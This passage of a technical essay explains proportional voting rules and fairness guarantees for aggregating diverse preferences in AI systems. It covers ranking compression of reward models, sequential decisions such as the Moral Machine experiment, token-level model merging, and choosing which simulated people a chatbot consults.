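PSC adapts a condition that the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed for committees in 1984. If a group of voters large enough to fill t quotas ranks some set of candidates above all others, at least t of those candidates must be elected, or the whole set if it has fewer than t. Tideman criticised this condition because a single outside candidate who breaks a group's agreement can make the group lose its claim. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) repairs this for committees and for single rankings, so that a group loses at most one seat for each such candidate. The version for k rankings still has the weakness.

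A small example from the ranking paper shows that the three conditions are independent. Of four people, two rank the candidates ABC, one ranks them BCA and one ranks them CAB. The aim is to produce two rankings, so the quota is two people.

| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB and CBA | Met | Fails: three people prefer B to C, but neither output does | Fails: two people have A and B on top, but neither output does |
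| BAC and CAB | Fails: two people put A first, but neither output does | Met | Fails, because of A again |
| ABC and BAC | Fails: two people have C in their top two, but neither output does | Fails: two people prefer C to A, but neither output does | Met |
| ABC and CAB | Met | Met | Met |

The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows that one output can sometimes meet all three conditions. Positional proportionality keeps popular candidates prominent, pairwise proportionality preserves the balance of opinion on each pair of candidates, and PSC protects groups that agree on which candidates belong at the top.

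### Two conditions that can always be met

For positional proportionality, the method fills in a table with k columns, one for each output ranking, and m rows, one for each place. In the example, two of the four people rank A first, so one output must too. All three candidates are in at least two people's top two, so each must appear in the top two of some output.

The procedure fills the table row by row. It enters A first, to meet A's claim to a first place, then C and B, to meet their claims to the top two. It then completes the table with one more copy of each candidate, because each must appear once in every ranking. The resulting rows are A C, B A and B C. The claims always fit because n people have only ℓn top-ℓ places between them, so the claims to the top ℓ rows can't add up to more than the ℓk cells there.

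The columns are now ABB and CAC, which aren't rankings, but swapping the two entries in the last row turns them into ABC and CAB. Swaps within a row don't affect anyone's claims, and Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that some rearrangement within rows always turns every column into a ranking. The theorem applies because each candidate appears k times and each row has only k cells, so any s candidates must be spread over at least s rows. We can therefore choose a different candidate from each row for the first column, then repeat this for the remaining columns.

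PSC needs a different argument, because meeting its claims in an arbitrary order can fail. The ranking paper gives an election with six people, four candidates and three output rankings, in which each of these sets must fill the top places of at least one output: A, C, D, AB, CD, ABC, ABD and ACD. An output that starts with A, B, D meets three of these claims, and one that starts with C, D, A meets three more. The last ranking would then have to put D first and also have A, B and C as its top three, which is impossible. If the first ranking starts with A, B, C instead, the last can be D, A, B, C, and all eight claims are met.

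The general proof treats each ranking as a path through growing sets, such as A, then AB, then ABC. It sends k/n units of flow along each person's path, for a total of k units. The flow through each set is then at least the number of output rankings that the set is entitled to. By a standard theorem about networks, if a fractional flow meets whole-number minimums like these, some whole-number flow does too. A whole-number flow of k units splits into k separate paths, which are the output rankings. Both methods run in polynomial time.

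### Why pairwise proportionality can fail

Pairwise proportionality can be impossible whenever there are at least two output rankings and at least two more people than outputs. In the simplest case, with four people and two outputs, both outputs must rank a above b if all four people do, and at least one output must if two people do.

The counterexample uses 24 candidates arranged in four rings of six. Call the members of a ring a1, b1, a2, b2, a3 and b3.

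- Exactly two people rank a1 above b1, and the same is true of a2 over b2 and a3 over b3.
- Everyone ranks b1 above a2, b2 above a3, and b3 above a1.
- Everyone ranks all the b's in one ring above all the a's in the next, and the fourth ring leads back to the first.

Suppose two output rankings met every claim. If one of them put every b above its own a in some ring, the other would have to put all three a's above their b's. Together with the unanimous preferences, this would give a1 > b1 > a2 > b2 > a3 > b3 > a1, which is impossible. So each output must put at least one a above its b in every ring. But that b is above every a in the next ring, so following the chain through all four rings puts a candidate above itself, which means no two rankings can meet every claim.

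The four people's rankings avoid this contradiction because each person ranks all the b's above all the a's in a different ring, and the other three rankings provide the missing support in that ring. Two rankings are too few to compensate for each other in this way.

Failures may be rare in practice. An exhaustive search with four people, two outputs and up to seven candidates found none. Nobody has proved or disproved that the outputs can always be chosen to fall short of each claim by at most one ranking. A weaker version that doubles the number of people needed for each claim is easy to satisfy but nearly worthless, because any ranking and its reverse, each making up about half of the outputs, would meet it, much like the opposed pair of reward models above.

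Pairwise proportionality is always possible when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Opinions about how long an answer should be might have this structure. When preferences are single-peaked, a polynomial-time method finds k rankings that meet all three conditions.

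Preferences are single-crossing if the people can be placed in a line so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers the first is at one end and everyone else is at the other. The method then picks voters at regular intervals along the line, such as the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th when there are 100 people and five outputs. The people who prefer one candidate to another are all next to each other, so any such group with at least t quotas of people includes at least t of the chosen voters. The method therefore satisfies pairwise proportionality and PSC, but it may not satisfy positional proportionality.

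Both structures reduce disagreement to something like a single scale. That seems plausible when answers differ only in length or formality, but less so when they differ in tone, politics and caution at once.

Even when preferences are single-peaked, choosing k people's own rankings can fail all three conditions, so the k rankings may have to be new. The ranking paper gives a single-peaked example with four people and two output rankings, in which each pair of people shares a claim that neither of the other two supports. Whichever two people's rankings are chosen, the other pair's claim goes unmet.

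### Exact and average guarantees

Random sampling still gives good calibration on average because a missed claim adds very little to the average error. The 24-candidate election has 276 pairs, so if two of four people prefer a to b and neither output ranks a above b, the squared error of 0.25 on that pair adds less than 0.001 to the average.

Where exact pairwise proportionality is possible, though, it gives a much stronger guarantee than sampling. The error on every pair is less than 1/k, because each side of a disagreement is entitled to its proportional share of the k rankings, rounded down. With eight rankings, every pair would be within 12.5 percentage points of the true share. Sampling eight people only guarantees a typical gap of at most about 18 points, and some pairs could be much further off.

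The two approaches also need different data. Pairwise calibration needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. It doesn't matter who they are, but many public data sets don't include multiple judgments of the same pair. Ranking compression needs each person to rank the same complete set of candidates, but RLHF raters often supply only a few scattered comparisons. Whether similar guarantees are possible with partial rankings is an open question.

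A trained ensemble can score answers to new prompts, whereas compressed rankings cover only the candidates that people ranked. A developer would still have to find reward models that reproduce those rankings and give sensible scores to other candidates. Halpern and colleagues leave that step open, and suggest that it may require limiting the output to rankings that a trainable reward model can express.

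## Sharing out a long series of decisions

The committees discussed so far consist of things that can coexist, such as principles or reward models, but many decisions allow only one outcome. A self-driving car, for example, can't both swerve and stay in its lane. A series of such decisions can still be shared, for instance by giving a minority its preferred outcome in 40 out of 100. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) work out what a fair division would be, and how much of it a voting rule can guarantee when future decisions aren't known in advance.

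### Proportionality across rounds

The model has n voters and T rounds. Each round has its own alternatives, each voter approves some of them, and the voting rule picks exactly one. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which they approve the decision. Each round works like a committee seat with its own pool of candidates, so a group that loses one round can't make up for it by taking two seats in the next.

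A group S agrees in a round if all its members approve the same alternative in that round. For every whole number ℓ, the conditions from committee elections then become the following.

- **Weak PJR:** if S agrees in every round and |S| ≥ ℓn/T, there are at least ℓ rounds in which some member of S approves the decision.
- **Weak EJR:** if S agrees in every round and |S| ≥ ℓn/T, at least one member of S approves ℓ or more decisions.
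- **PJR and EJR:** the same two guarantees for a group that agrees in only t of the T rounds, provided that |S| ≥ ℓn/t.

Under the last two, 40% of the voters who agree in half of the rounds can claim 20% of all decisions, rounded down. (The 2024 version of the paper used the names "PJR" and "EJR" for the weak conditions and put "strong" in front of the others.)

The paper illustrates the conditions with four voters and eight rounds.

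| Voter | Approves in rounds 1 to 6 | Approves in rounds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half of the electorate and agree on a in every round, so all four conditions give them a claim to four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree on d in six rounds, so PJR and EJR give them a claim to three. The weak conditions give them no claim as a pair, because they don't agree in every round. But a single voter counts as a group that always agrees, and each of these two is a quarter of the electorate, so each still has a claim to two decisions under the weak conditions.

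| Decisions, in order | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in all eight rounds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| d twice, then a six times | Met | Fails | Met | Fails |
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | Met | Met | Fails | Fails |
| d four times, then a four times | Met | Met | Met | Met |

In the second sequence, voters 3 and 4 get only two rounds between them. In the third, voters 1 and 2 get four rounds between them, but each approves only two decisions.

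A group that agrees less often loses part of its claim, which may seem harsh because in a committee election, a group large enough for ℓ seats needs only ℓ shared candidates. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, prove that the same rule is impossible for a series of decisions. Take 800 voters and 40 rounds, so that 20 voters can claim one decision. In each of the first four rounds, every set of 100 voters has an alternative that exactly those 100 approve. In the other 36 rounds, no two voters approve the same alternative. The first four decisions please at most 400 voters and the rest at most 36, which leaves at least 364 with nothing. Any 100 of these agreed in four rounds and are numerous enough to claim five decisions, but some such group gets nothing whichever alternatives are chosen.

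### What a rule can promise without seeing the future

The guarantees depend on how much the rule knows when it makes each decision.

| What the rule knows | Rule | Strictest conditions it always meets | What it can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes up to the current round | Sequential Phragmén | PJR | Weak EJR |
| The same, plus the number of rounds | Method of Equal Shares | Weak EJR | PJR |
| All votes in advance | PAV | EJR | None of the four |

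Phragmén's rule for rounds uses loads instead of money. Each decision adds a total load of 1 to the voters who approve it, filling up the least loaded first until those who receive any load are at the same level. The rule picks the alternative for which this level is lowest. Suppose 60 voters always want one thing and 40 always want another. Each win adds 1/60 to the load of every voter in the larger group, or 1/40 in the smaller group. Three wins for the larger group and two for the smaller bring everyone to the same load, 1/20, so in every five rounds the larger group wins three and the smaller group wins two.

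To prove that this rule meets PJR, suppose that 40 of 100 voters agree in ten rounds, which entitles them to four decisions, but they get at most three. Together they carry a load of at most 3, so in any of those ten rounds their shared alternative had a level of at most 4/40, or 0.1, and any alternative that beat it had a level no higher than that. The other 60 voters therefore took on at most 60 × 0.1 = 6 units of load in the rounds the forty lost. But the forty lost at least seven of the ten rounds, and each of those decisions placed a full unit of load on the others, for a total of at least seven, which is a contradiction.

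This result was surprising because Bulteau and colleagues, who introduced Weak PJR and PJR for rounds in 2021, had conjectured that no fast method could meet even Weak PJR. Phragmén's rule decides each round without considering later ones, so its guarantee holds after every round. This makes it suitable for a chatbot, whose series of conversations has no fixed end.

Equal Shares requires T in advance, because it charges n/T for each decision. It can fail badly when a group agrees only in the early rounds. Suppose there are 100 voters and ten rounds. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters approve a and 30 approve b. In the last three, the seventy approve c and each of the thirty approves something different. The seventy buy a seven times and run out of money. Each of the thirty still has their full budget of one unit, but a decision costs ten units and no two of them now want the same thing.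 The method stops, and most of the usual ways to fill the remaining rounds pick c. The thirty then get nothing in ten rounds, although PJR entitles them to two decisions. When voters can still afford a decision in the last round, Equal Shares always satisfies PJR.

Chandak and colleagues report a proof by Elkind and colleagues that no rule can always meet EJR without information about future votes, even if the number of rounds is known in advance. It is still unknown whether a rule can meet Weak EJR without any information about the future. Finding such a rule would also settle the old question of whether a committee rule can meet EJR and never drop a winner when the committee gains a seat.

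Looking ahead also prevents waste. In another of the paper's examples, two of seven voters share a favourite in the first two of seven rounds and then want different things, while the other five always agree with each other. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares give the five the first five rounds and the other two one late round each. Giving those two their shared favourite in both early rounds would have satisfied each of them twice instead of once, and the five would still have got five rounds. PAV never misses an improvement of this kind, but the faster version that makes one swap at a time can miss it.

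On real ballots, PAV's advantage came with only a small drop in average satisfaction. Shasta County, California, publishes anonymous records of each voter's choices on all the offices and ballot questions in the 2022 general election, about 32 per district. When the most popular option won each contest, as actually happened, the average voter had voted for 60% of the outcomes and the voter at the 25th percentile for 25%. Under PAV, these figures would have been 58% and 34%. However, PAV would have given some offices to candidates who lost their race, which voters may find hard to accept.

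### Letting models of people vote

Few people want to vote on thousands of decisions. In a virtual democracy, a developer collects some judgements from each person, fits a model that predicts that person's preferences, and uses the models' predictions as votes whenever a decision comes up. Researchers have built prototypes for the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, matching kidney donors with patients, and distributing donated food.

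Peters cites a 2023 paper by Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, which objects to the way many of these systems combine votes. If most of the models have similar preferences, those preferences prevail in every future decision. Averaging everyone's models into one, as some systems do, doesn't help. Suppose 60 people's models give some feature of a decision a weight of +1 and 40 people's models give it −1. The averaged model gives it +0.2, so the feature always counts in the direction the 60 prefer. The emoji example has the same problem, with raters instead of models.

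A proportional rule is the obvious remedy, but errors in the models' predictions can do more harm under it than under majority voting. When a decision is chosen, Phragmén's rule counts it as a win for every voter predicted to approve of it. If a model wrongly predicts that the voter it represents likes the decision, that voter gets a bad outcome and also loses influence over the next one. Under majority voting, the same error can lead to a bad outcome but doesn't reduce the voter's later influence.

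### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested the remedy on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it must injure one group of people or another. Millions of the answers are public. An earlier prototype fitted a model to each respondent, but 13 comparisons per person are too few for an accurate model. Chandak and colleagues instead treated each of 197 countries as one voter. According to AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work, each country's model was trained on an average of about 200 comparisons.

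The alternative to this virtual parliament of countries was a single pooled model trained on 100 comparisons from each country. If pooling blends views fairly, equal amounts of data should give each country about equal influence.

The researchers generated 100 rounds, each with 100 possible outcomes, and had each country approve the outcome its model scored highest. When the outcomes were drawn at random, the countries mostly agreed, so the choice of rule made little difference. For a harder test, the researchers drew each round's outcomes from the 500, out of 240,000, that the country models ranked most differently. The results below are averages over 1,000 runs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between countries and is 0 when every country approves the same number of decisions.

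| Method | Decisions approved by the average country | By the country at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
| Most approvals in each round | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| PAV | 76% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 75% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 74% | 37% | 0.15 |
| Countries take turns | 48% | 21% | 0.18 |

The clearest finding, in the first two rows, is that the pooled model behaved like a majority vote. It picked the same outcome as the majority vote in 87% of rounds, but agreed with PAV in only 76%. Balanced training data did not produce balanced decisions, which fits the earlier result that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons reproduces a Borda election.

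The gain from proportional rules is much less impressive. Under PAV, the average country loses seven percentage points and the country at the 25th percentile gains three. The proportional rules' Gini coefficients are smaller by only 0.01 or 0.02, though the paper calls them "much smaller". That description better fits the older results Peters reported in an October 2024 talk, where the coefficients were 0.35 for the pooled model, 0.34 for majority voting and 0.12 to 0.18 for the proportional rules. Anyone who cites the experiment should use the newer figures.

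There was also little injustice to correct. If the average country approved 83% of the pooled model's decisions, the least satisfied quarter must have approved at least 30% on average, even if the other countries approved every decision. PJR would entitle a united quarter of the voters to only 25%. Smaller groups may still have done badly, but these averages can't show it.

The voters were countries, so a country with a million people had the same weight as one with a billion, and each country's model had already averaged out the disagreements among its people. Chandak and colleagues chose the data for convenience, and say they don't consider the ethics of self-driving cars a promising use for their rules.

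### Training prompts as rounds

Peters's idea of tracking raters across prompts fits this model if each training prompt is a round and each rater is a voter. Developers collect the prompts and judgements before training, so they could even use PAV, which needs all the votes in advance.

The first obstacle is that the developer needs to know which rater made which judgement, and Peters says that researchers would first have to assemble data sets that record this. Each rater also sees only a few prompts. If no two raters judge the same prompt, no group of two or more agrees in any round, so none of the conditions guarantees such a group anything. The rules would also need adapting, since they take approvals as input and raters usually supply comparisons.

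Peters also asks whether proportionality might go "missing" later, when the developer fits the reward model or trains the policy, and the arithmetic of RLHF suggests that it easily could. Suppose a proportional rule picks the plain answer on 60 prompts and the answer with emojis on 40. If nothing in the prompts predicts which answer was picked, the best-fitting reward model scores the plain answer about 0.4 higher on every prompt, exactly as it did when the raw comparisons were pooled. A policy trained with a weak penalty would again almost never use emojis, so balancing the decisions between raters would have had no effect.

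Sharing out the decisions would work better if the split followed a pattern that the reward model could learn, such as using emojis in travel tips but not in legal advice. A rule that only counts wins wouldn't tend to produce it unless the raters' votes differed between topics. Without such a pattern, the developer would have to keep the proportions in another form, such as the weighted set of reward models used in pairwise calibration.

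### Merging language models token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Peters suggests running several models on the same prompt and treating each token as a round. Each model approves the tokens it assigns more than some minimum probability, Phragmén's rule picks one, and all the models continue from that token. The user can give the models different weights.

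Peters suggests several uses. A committee could draft a compromise document by having one model per member argue for that member's views. A user could set how often a chatbot searches the web or runs code by weighting models that each favour one tool. Voting might also reduce false statements, because models that invent facts will probably invent different ones, while models that know the answer will agree. Peters expects that majority voting may work better than a proportional rule here, which makes sense, since there is no reason to give errors proportional influence.

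Sharing out text one token at a time causes two problems. If two models with weights of 60 and 40 disagree about every token, Phragmén's rule never gives the one with less weight two tokens in a row, so it can't finish a sentence of its own. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their models hard to combine. Voting on whole sentences would solve both problems, but two models would hardly ever propose the same sentence, even when they agree about what to say. Voting would then lose its usefulness, because it could no longer identify what the models agree on.

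A subtler difficulty is that each model's votes depend on the text already written. Peters imagines a model instructed to use as many emojis as possible, which loses the vote for hundreds of tokens. Because the text so far contains no emojis, the most natural continuation doesn't either, and the model may begin to vote with the majority. Phragmén's rule would count each of those votes as a win for the model, since it approved the token that won. The final text could therefore satisfy PJR without containing a single emoji.

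Running five models also costs at least five times as much as running one, and with common commercial interfaces the user would have to resend the whole text for every new token. Approvals discard much of the information in the probabilities, so Peters would like rules that use the probabilities directly.

### Decisions that depend on each other

The emoji model gives in because each token affects what makes sense next. The theory treats every round as separate, but decisions in politics and in AI are often linked. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their rules could help a coalition government write its programme, and mention the German coalition of 2021 to 2025, whose three parties had won 26%, 15% and 12% of the vote. On twenty separate questions, these parties could claim at least nine, five and four decisions respectively. But if one party sets taxes and another sets spending, the result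 may be a budget that neither would have chosen.

Suppose a company asks 100 people whether its chatbot should store what users tell it about themselves, and whether it should use this information to personalise its answers. Sixty people want both and forty want neither. Under Phragmén's rule, the sixty win the first question and the forty win the second, so the chatbot stores personal details and never uses them. Nobody wanted this outcome, since the sixty get no benefit from the storage and the forty still have their details on file.

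Proportional approval voting (PAV) does no better. Granting the sixty both wishes scores 60 × 1.5 = 90 points, while splitting the questions either way scores 100, so PAV chooses a split. One such split would require a chatbot to personalise its answers without remembering anything.

Chandak and colleagues point out that when decisions come one at a time, voters can adjust their later votes to earlier results. This helps if the forty stop minding personalisation once the data are stored. If they still mind, the company could combine the two questions into one vote between "both" and "neither". That rules out the absurd outcomes, but the sixty then win everything. Each merger also leaves fewer decisions to share out, and if all the decisions depend on each other, only one vote remains. Researchers have extended the model to cover some kinds of dependence, but no rule can divide decisions that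 only make sense together.

### Moral theories as voters

The voters can also be moral theories. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates deliberate, bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Chandak and colleagues describe the philosophical work on how such a parliament should vote as preliminary. They propose their own rules because a parliament makes many decisions.

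A person might give 60% credence to a moral theory based on consequences, 30% to one based on rights and 10% to one based on virtues. If each theory approved a different act in each of ten decisions, Weak PJR would require choosing the first theory's act in six decisions, the second's in three and the third's in one. When all three approve the same act, as they presumably would in most everyday situations, a proportional rule can choose that act.

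The case for sharing decisions is weaker between theories than between people, because a false theory can't have a grievance about losing every vote, as a minority of people can. Suppose exactly one of the three theories is true. Someone who follows the most likely theory in all ten decisions will get 10 × 0.6 = 6 right on average, while someone who divides them six, three and one will get 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. But dividing them guarantees at least one right decision, whereas following the most likely theory has a 40% chance of getting all ten wrong. Proportional sharing between theories is therefore a kind of insurance, and whether it is worth the lower expected number of right decisions depends on how much worse it is to be always wrong than often wrong.

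One of Bostrom's delegates, whose theory treats one of the ten decisions as grave and the rest as trivial, could also give up its other claims in return for that one. Approval votes can't express how much a decision matters, so the voting rules count all ten the same.

### Rounds with unequal stakes

Giving a group its proportional share of decisions may not give it a proportional share of the value, because some decisions matter more than others. Suppose a group of sixty voters and a group of forty disagree about ten decisions, and everyone thinks that one decision matters twenty times as much as each of the others. If the others are worth one point each, the total is 29 points. A proportional rule that ignores importance gives the smaller group four decisions. If the important one is among them, the group gets 23 of the 29 points, or 79%. If it isn't, the group gets 4 points, or 14%.

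Chandak and colleagues mention weighting rounds by importance as a possible extension. For instance, the important decision could place a load of 20 on its supporters instead of 1. If it comes first, the sixty win it and take on a load of 20/60 each, which is enough for the forty to win all nine of the other decisions. The forty then get 31% of the total value. This is as close to 40% as possible, since winning the important decision would give them at least 69%.

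If the important decision comes last, the weights don't help the forty. They have won three or four of the minor decisions by then, and when the sixty win the important one, no rounds remain to compensate them. The forty finish with 10% to 14% of the total weight. If all the votes were known in advance, a rule could have given the forty all nine minor decisions, whether the important one came first or last. A system that makes its decisions one at a time can compensate a group only if enough decisions of similar weight are still to come.

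The example also assumes that everyone agrees on how much each decision matters. Chandak and colleagues note that some issues may matter more to certain minority groups, and suggest letting voters give numerical scores or rankings instead of approvals. In the college-admissions example, whether the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant matters a great deal to some students and very little to the rest. A developer who sets one weight for everybody has to decide whose view of the stakes to use, while letting people set their own weights gives them a reason to exaggerate.

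## Choosing which simulated people to consult

Models of people can cast votes, as in a virtual democracy, but they can also produce written opinions. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbots consult such models on contested questions, a method they call simulation-augmented generation (SAGE). Suppose a user asks whether their country should have compulsory military service. The chatbot picks a relevant population, such as the country's residents, and asks simulated members of it, each a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular individual would. It combines the replies into one answer and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

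Such questions have no correct answer to check against. Milli and colleagues argue that the main danger is therefore influence rather than error, because a chatbot may steer users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own.

Putting every question to a thousand simulated people would be slow and expensive, and their replies would leave little room for the rest of the conversation. SAGE therefore includes a routing step that picks a few of them for each prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick about 10 out of 1,000 so that their replies represent everyone, including the millions of people whom nobody has simulated. Generative social choice could also produce a representative slate, but it needs many calls to a language model for every question. An earlier proposal, modular pluralism,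 costs little to run but consults the same few community models on every topic, even though a group that represents a country well on military service may represent it badly on wedding etiquette.

### Buying replies as the threshold falls

Each simulated person's reply is a candidate for a slate of k replies. As before, n is the number of people and q = n/k is the quota. Each person scores the replies with their own reward function instead of approving or rejecting them.

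Kraiczy and colleagues use a condition that builds on PJR+, which Brill and Peters introduced alongside EJR+. PJR+ requires that whenever at least ℓq people all approve the same losing candidate, at least ℓ winners each have a supporter among those people. The version for rewards replaces approval with a comparison.

**Reward PJR+** requires that if |S| ≥ ℓq and every member of S values some reply outside the slate at v or more, then at least ℓ replies on the slate are each worth v or more to at least one member of S.

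The more strongly a group agrees on a missing reply, the more its members can therefore demand to like the replies that are chosen. Like PJR, the condition can be met even if different members of the group like different replies.

The expanding approvals rule, which Aziz and Lee devised for rankings, always finds such a slate.

1. As in the Method of Equal Shares, everyone starts with one unit of money, and a reply costs q units.
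2. A threshold starts at the highest possible reward and falls steadily. People approve every reply that is worth at least the threshold to them, so they approve more and more replies.
3. As soon as the supporters of a reply have q units between them, they buy it. The threshold then keeps falling until the slate is full.

The proof resembles the one that Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR. If a losing reply is worth at least τ to each of ℓq people, they would have bought it by the time the threshold fell to τ, unless they had already helped pay for at least ℓ other replies, each worth at least τ to everyone who paid for it.

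The rule can leave small minorities with none of their own replies on the slate. Suppose six people are filling three places, and the price of each reply is 2. Four people write the same reply, worth 1 to each of them. The other two, Eve and Frank, each write a reply worth 1 to its author and 0 to the other. The majority's reply is worth 0.5 to both of them. At a threshold of 1, the four buy two copies of their reply, which count as separate candidates. At 0.5, Eve and Frank both approve a third copy and have just enough to buy it, so the majority's reply fills all three places.

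A slate of two copies and Eve's reply would also have met reward PJR+, so the condition would have allowed a dissenting reply. Neither Eve nor Frank alone makes up a quota, and the rule spends their money on the reply they can agree on soonest. This is reasonable if the slate is supposed to show how opinion is distributed, but less helpful to a user who wants to know what the disagreement is about.

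### People and replies as points

To avoid generating 1,000 replies and discarding 990, the chatbot must choose people before they answer. Kraiczy and colleagues make this possible by assuming that rewards factorise. For a given prompt, each person i has a list of numbers φ, and each reply o has a list ψ with the same number of entries. The reward is the sum of the products of matching entries, r = φ · ψ. Both lists are treated as vectors and scaled to length 1, so they are points on a sphere, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 for opposites.

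The paper also assumes that everyone has an ideal reply, located at exactly their own point. If simulated people give their ideal replies, each reply's position is known before it is generated. The chatbot can then run the voting rule on the people's positions and generate only the ten replies it needs.

These are strong assumptions. Two people who want the same reply must also agree about every other reply. Everyone's best reply is worth exactly 1, so the rewards can't show that the Pell Grant matters more to one student than to another.

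When people and replies are on the same map, choosing whom to consult is a proportional clustering problem, in which a computer picks k points to represent many and closeness replaces approval. Kellerhals and Peters (2023) showed in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* how to adapt conditions for approval votes to clustering. Each person is treated as approving every candidate within a given distance, and the condition must hold for every distance. He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) applied this method to PJR+ in *Check, Please*.

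mPJR+ applies to every group S with |S| ≥ ℓq. For every candidate c outside the slate, it requires at least ℓ members of the slate to each be at least as close to some member of S as c is to the member of S furthest from c.

When rewards factorise, this is the same condition as reward PJR+, because a smaller distance always means a higher reward. The expanding approvals rule also carries over, in a version from *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023). A circle grows around every candidate at the same speed, and the people inside it use up voting weight to elect the candidate once they have enough between them. The original analysis allowed for a number of steps proportional to k²n⁴, or 10^14 for ten places (k) and 1,000 people (n). Kraiczy and colleagues reduced this to n² log n, roughly ten million, which is fast enough to run for every prompt.

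The most common clustering method, k-means, splits the points into k groups to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. It doesn't satisfy mPJR+. In the example with Eve, Frank and the four, it picks one person from each of the three positions, so the four get only one reply even though they fill two quotas.

Stricter conditions may be impossible to meet. In clustering, a slate is usually said to be in the core if no full quota of people would all be closer to some other point than to their nearest point on the slate. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026) reviews the known results. In some cases, whatever the slate, a quota of people could all cut their distance almost in half by switching to another point. The best general guarantee is that there is always a slate for which no quota could all cut their distance by a factor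 of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4. So the core can be empty in clustering, although a theorem shows that it never is for approval votes.

Checking a slate is also harder for mPJR+ than for EJR+. He and colleagues found a method whose running time doubles with each extra place, which is manageable for ten places but not for fifty. For larger slates, they propose a weaker test that checks only the tightest group around each losing candidate. A slate that passes can still violate mPJR+, but by at most a factor of three in distance.

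### From a sample to a country

Simulating every resident of a country is unrealistic, so Kraiczy and colleagues simulate a random sample and ask what its slate guarantees to everyone else. A group can only go unnoticed if the sample contains too few of its members. For any one group, the chance that its share of the sample is more than ε below its share of the population shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The proof needs this to hold for only k groups around each person, namely the nearest people who together are large enough for one place, two places and so on. For a population of N people and a permitted failure probability δ, the required sample is

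n = log(2kN/δ) / (2ε²).

The population appears only inside the logarithm. With ten places, δ = 5% and ε = 4 percentage points, a country the size of the United States needs about 8,000 simulated people and the whole world about 9,000. (Kraiczy and colleagues give 9,000 as the figure for ε = 3 points, but their formula then yields about 16,000.)

The guarantee is weaker for the sample of 1,000 that the paper uses as its main illustration. For the United States, ε is about 11 percentage points at that size, so a group is guaranteed one reply out of ten only if it makes up about 21% of the population, rather than the proportional 10%. ε is larger than the roughly three-point margin of error for one question in a poll of 1,000 people because the bound has to hold for an enormous number of groups at once. The bound describes the worst case, so typical samples may do better.

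When only a sample of people is simulated, the guaranteed replies can also be further from a group's views. If all members of a group are within β degrees of some reply that isn't on the slate, the slate must contain replies within 4β degrees of them. A group that agrees to within 10 degrees would be guaranteed a reward of 0.98 if everyone were simulated, but only 0.77 with a sample. Once β reaches 45 degrees, any reply satisfies the guarantee, because no angle between a person and a reply exceeds 180 degrees.

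### How errors add up

In practice, nobody has the reward functions. A chatbot company might only have an embedding model and simulated people who return text. The embedding model turns each text into a point, so that people tend to agree with texts close to their own. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore train a predictor that uses little compute. Given a prompt and a summary of a person, it estimates the point for that person's simulated reply without generating the reply. The rule uses these estimates to pick the k people to query.

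The method has two kinds of error. The fidelity gap α is the largest angle between a person's ideal reply and their simulation's reply. The prediction error η is the largest angle between a simulated reply and its predicted position. The paper proves that a group within an angle β of a missing reply still gets its share of replies, but those replies are only guaranteed to be within β + 2α + 4η of the group.

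The errors count several times because the proof converts positions in both directions. Moving from what people want to the predicted positions, where the rule operates, adds α + 2η, and moving back to what the selected simulations write adds the same amount again. With β and α both at 10 degrees and η at 5, the total is 50 degrees, which gives a reward of 0.64. Doubling both errors brings the total to 90 degrees and the reward to zero. Both α and η are maximums over everybody in the pool, so one badly simulated person is enough to make the bound useless, though it probably wouldn't ruin the slate itself.

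A developer can measure η by generating all the replies and comparing them with the predictions. Measuring α requires knowing what the real people would have wanted.

### Two experiments on simulated opinion

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on political questions and on personal advice. The political data came from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's. In one session, 310 people chosen to match the US population answered four questions about the 2024 campus protests. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer as each participant, given that person's demographic details, answers and votes. Four questions are too few for training and testing, so Claude Opus 4.6 chose ten topics on which the earlier answers should predict a person's views and wrote 1,000 new questions across them.

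The advice data came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was at fault. The dataset covers 992 posts and 4,567 users, but the evaluation used only 300 of those users because checking mPJR+ is slow. The simulator, HumanLM, had been trained on this forum to reproduce users' emotions and stances.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing a slate. For each test prompt and each slate size from three to ten, they checked whether each method's slate met mPJR+.

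| Method | Replies generated | How often the slate met mPJR+ |
|---|---|---|
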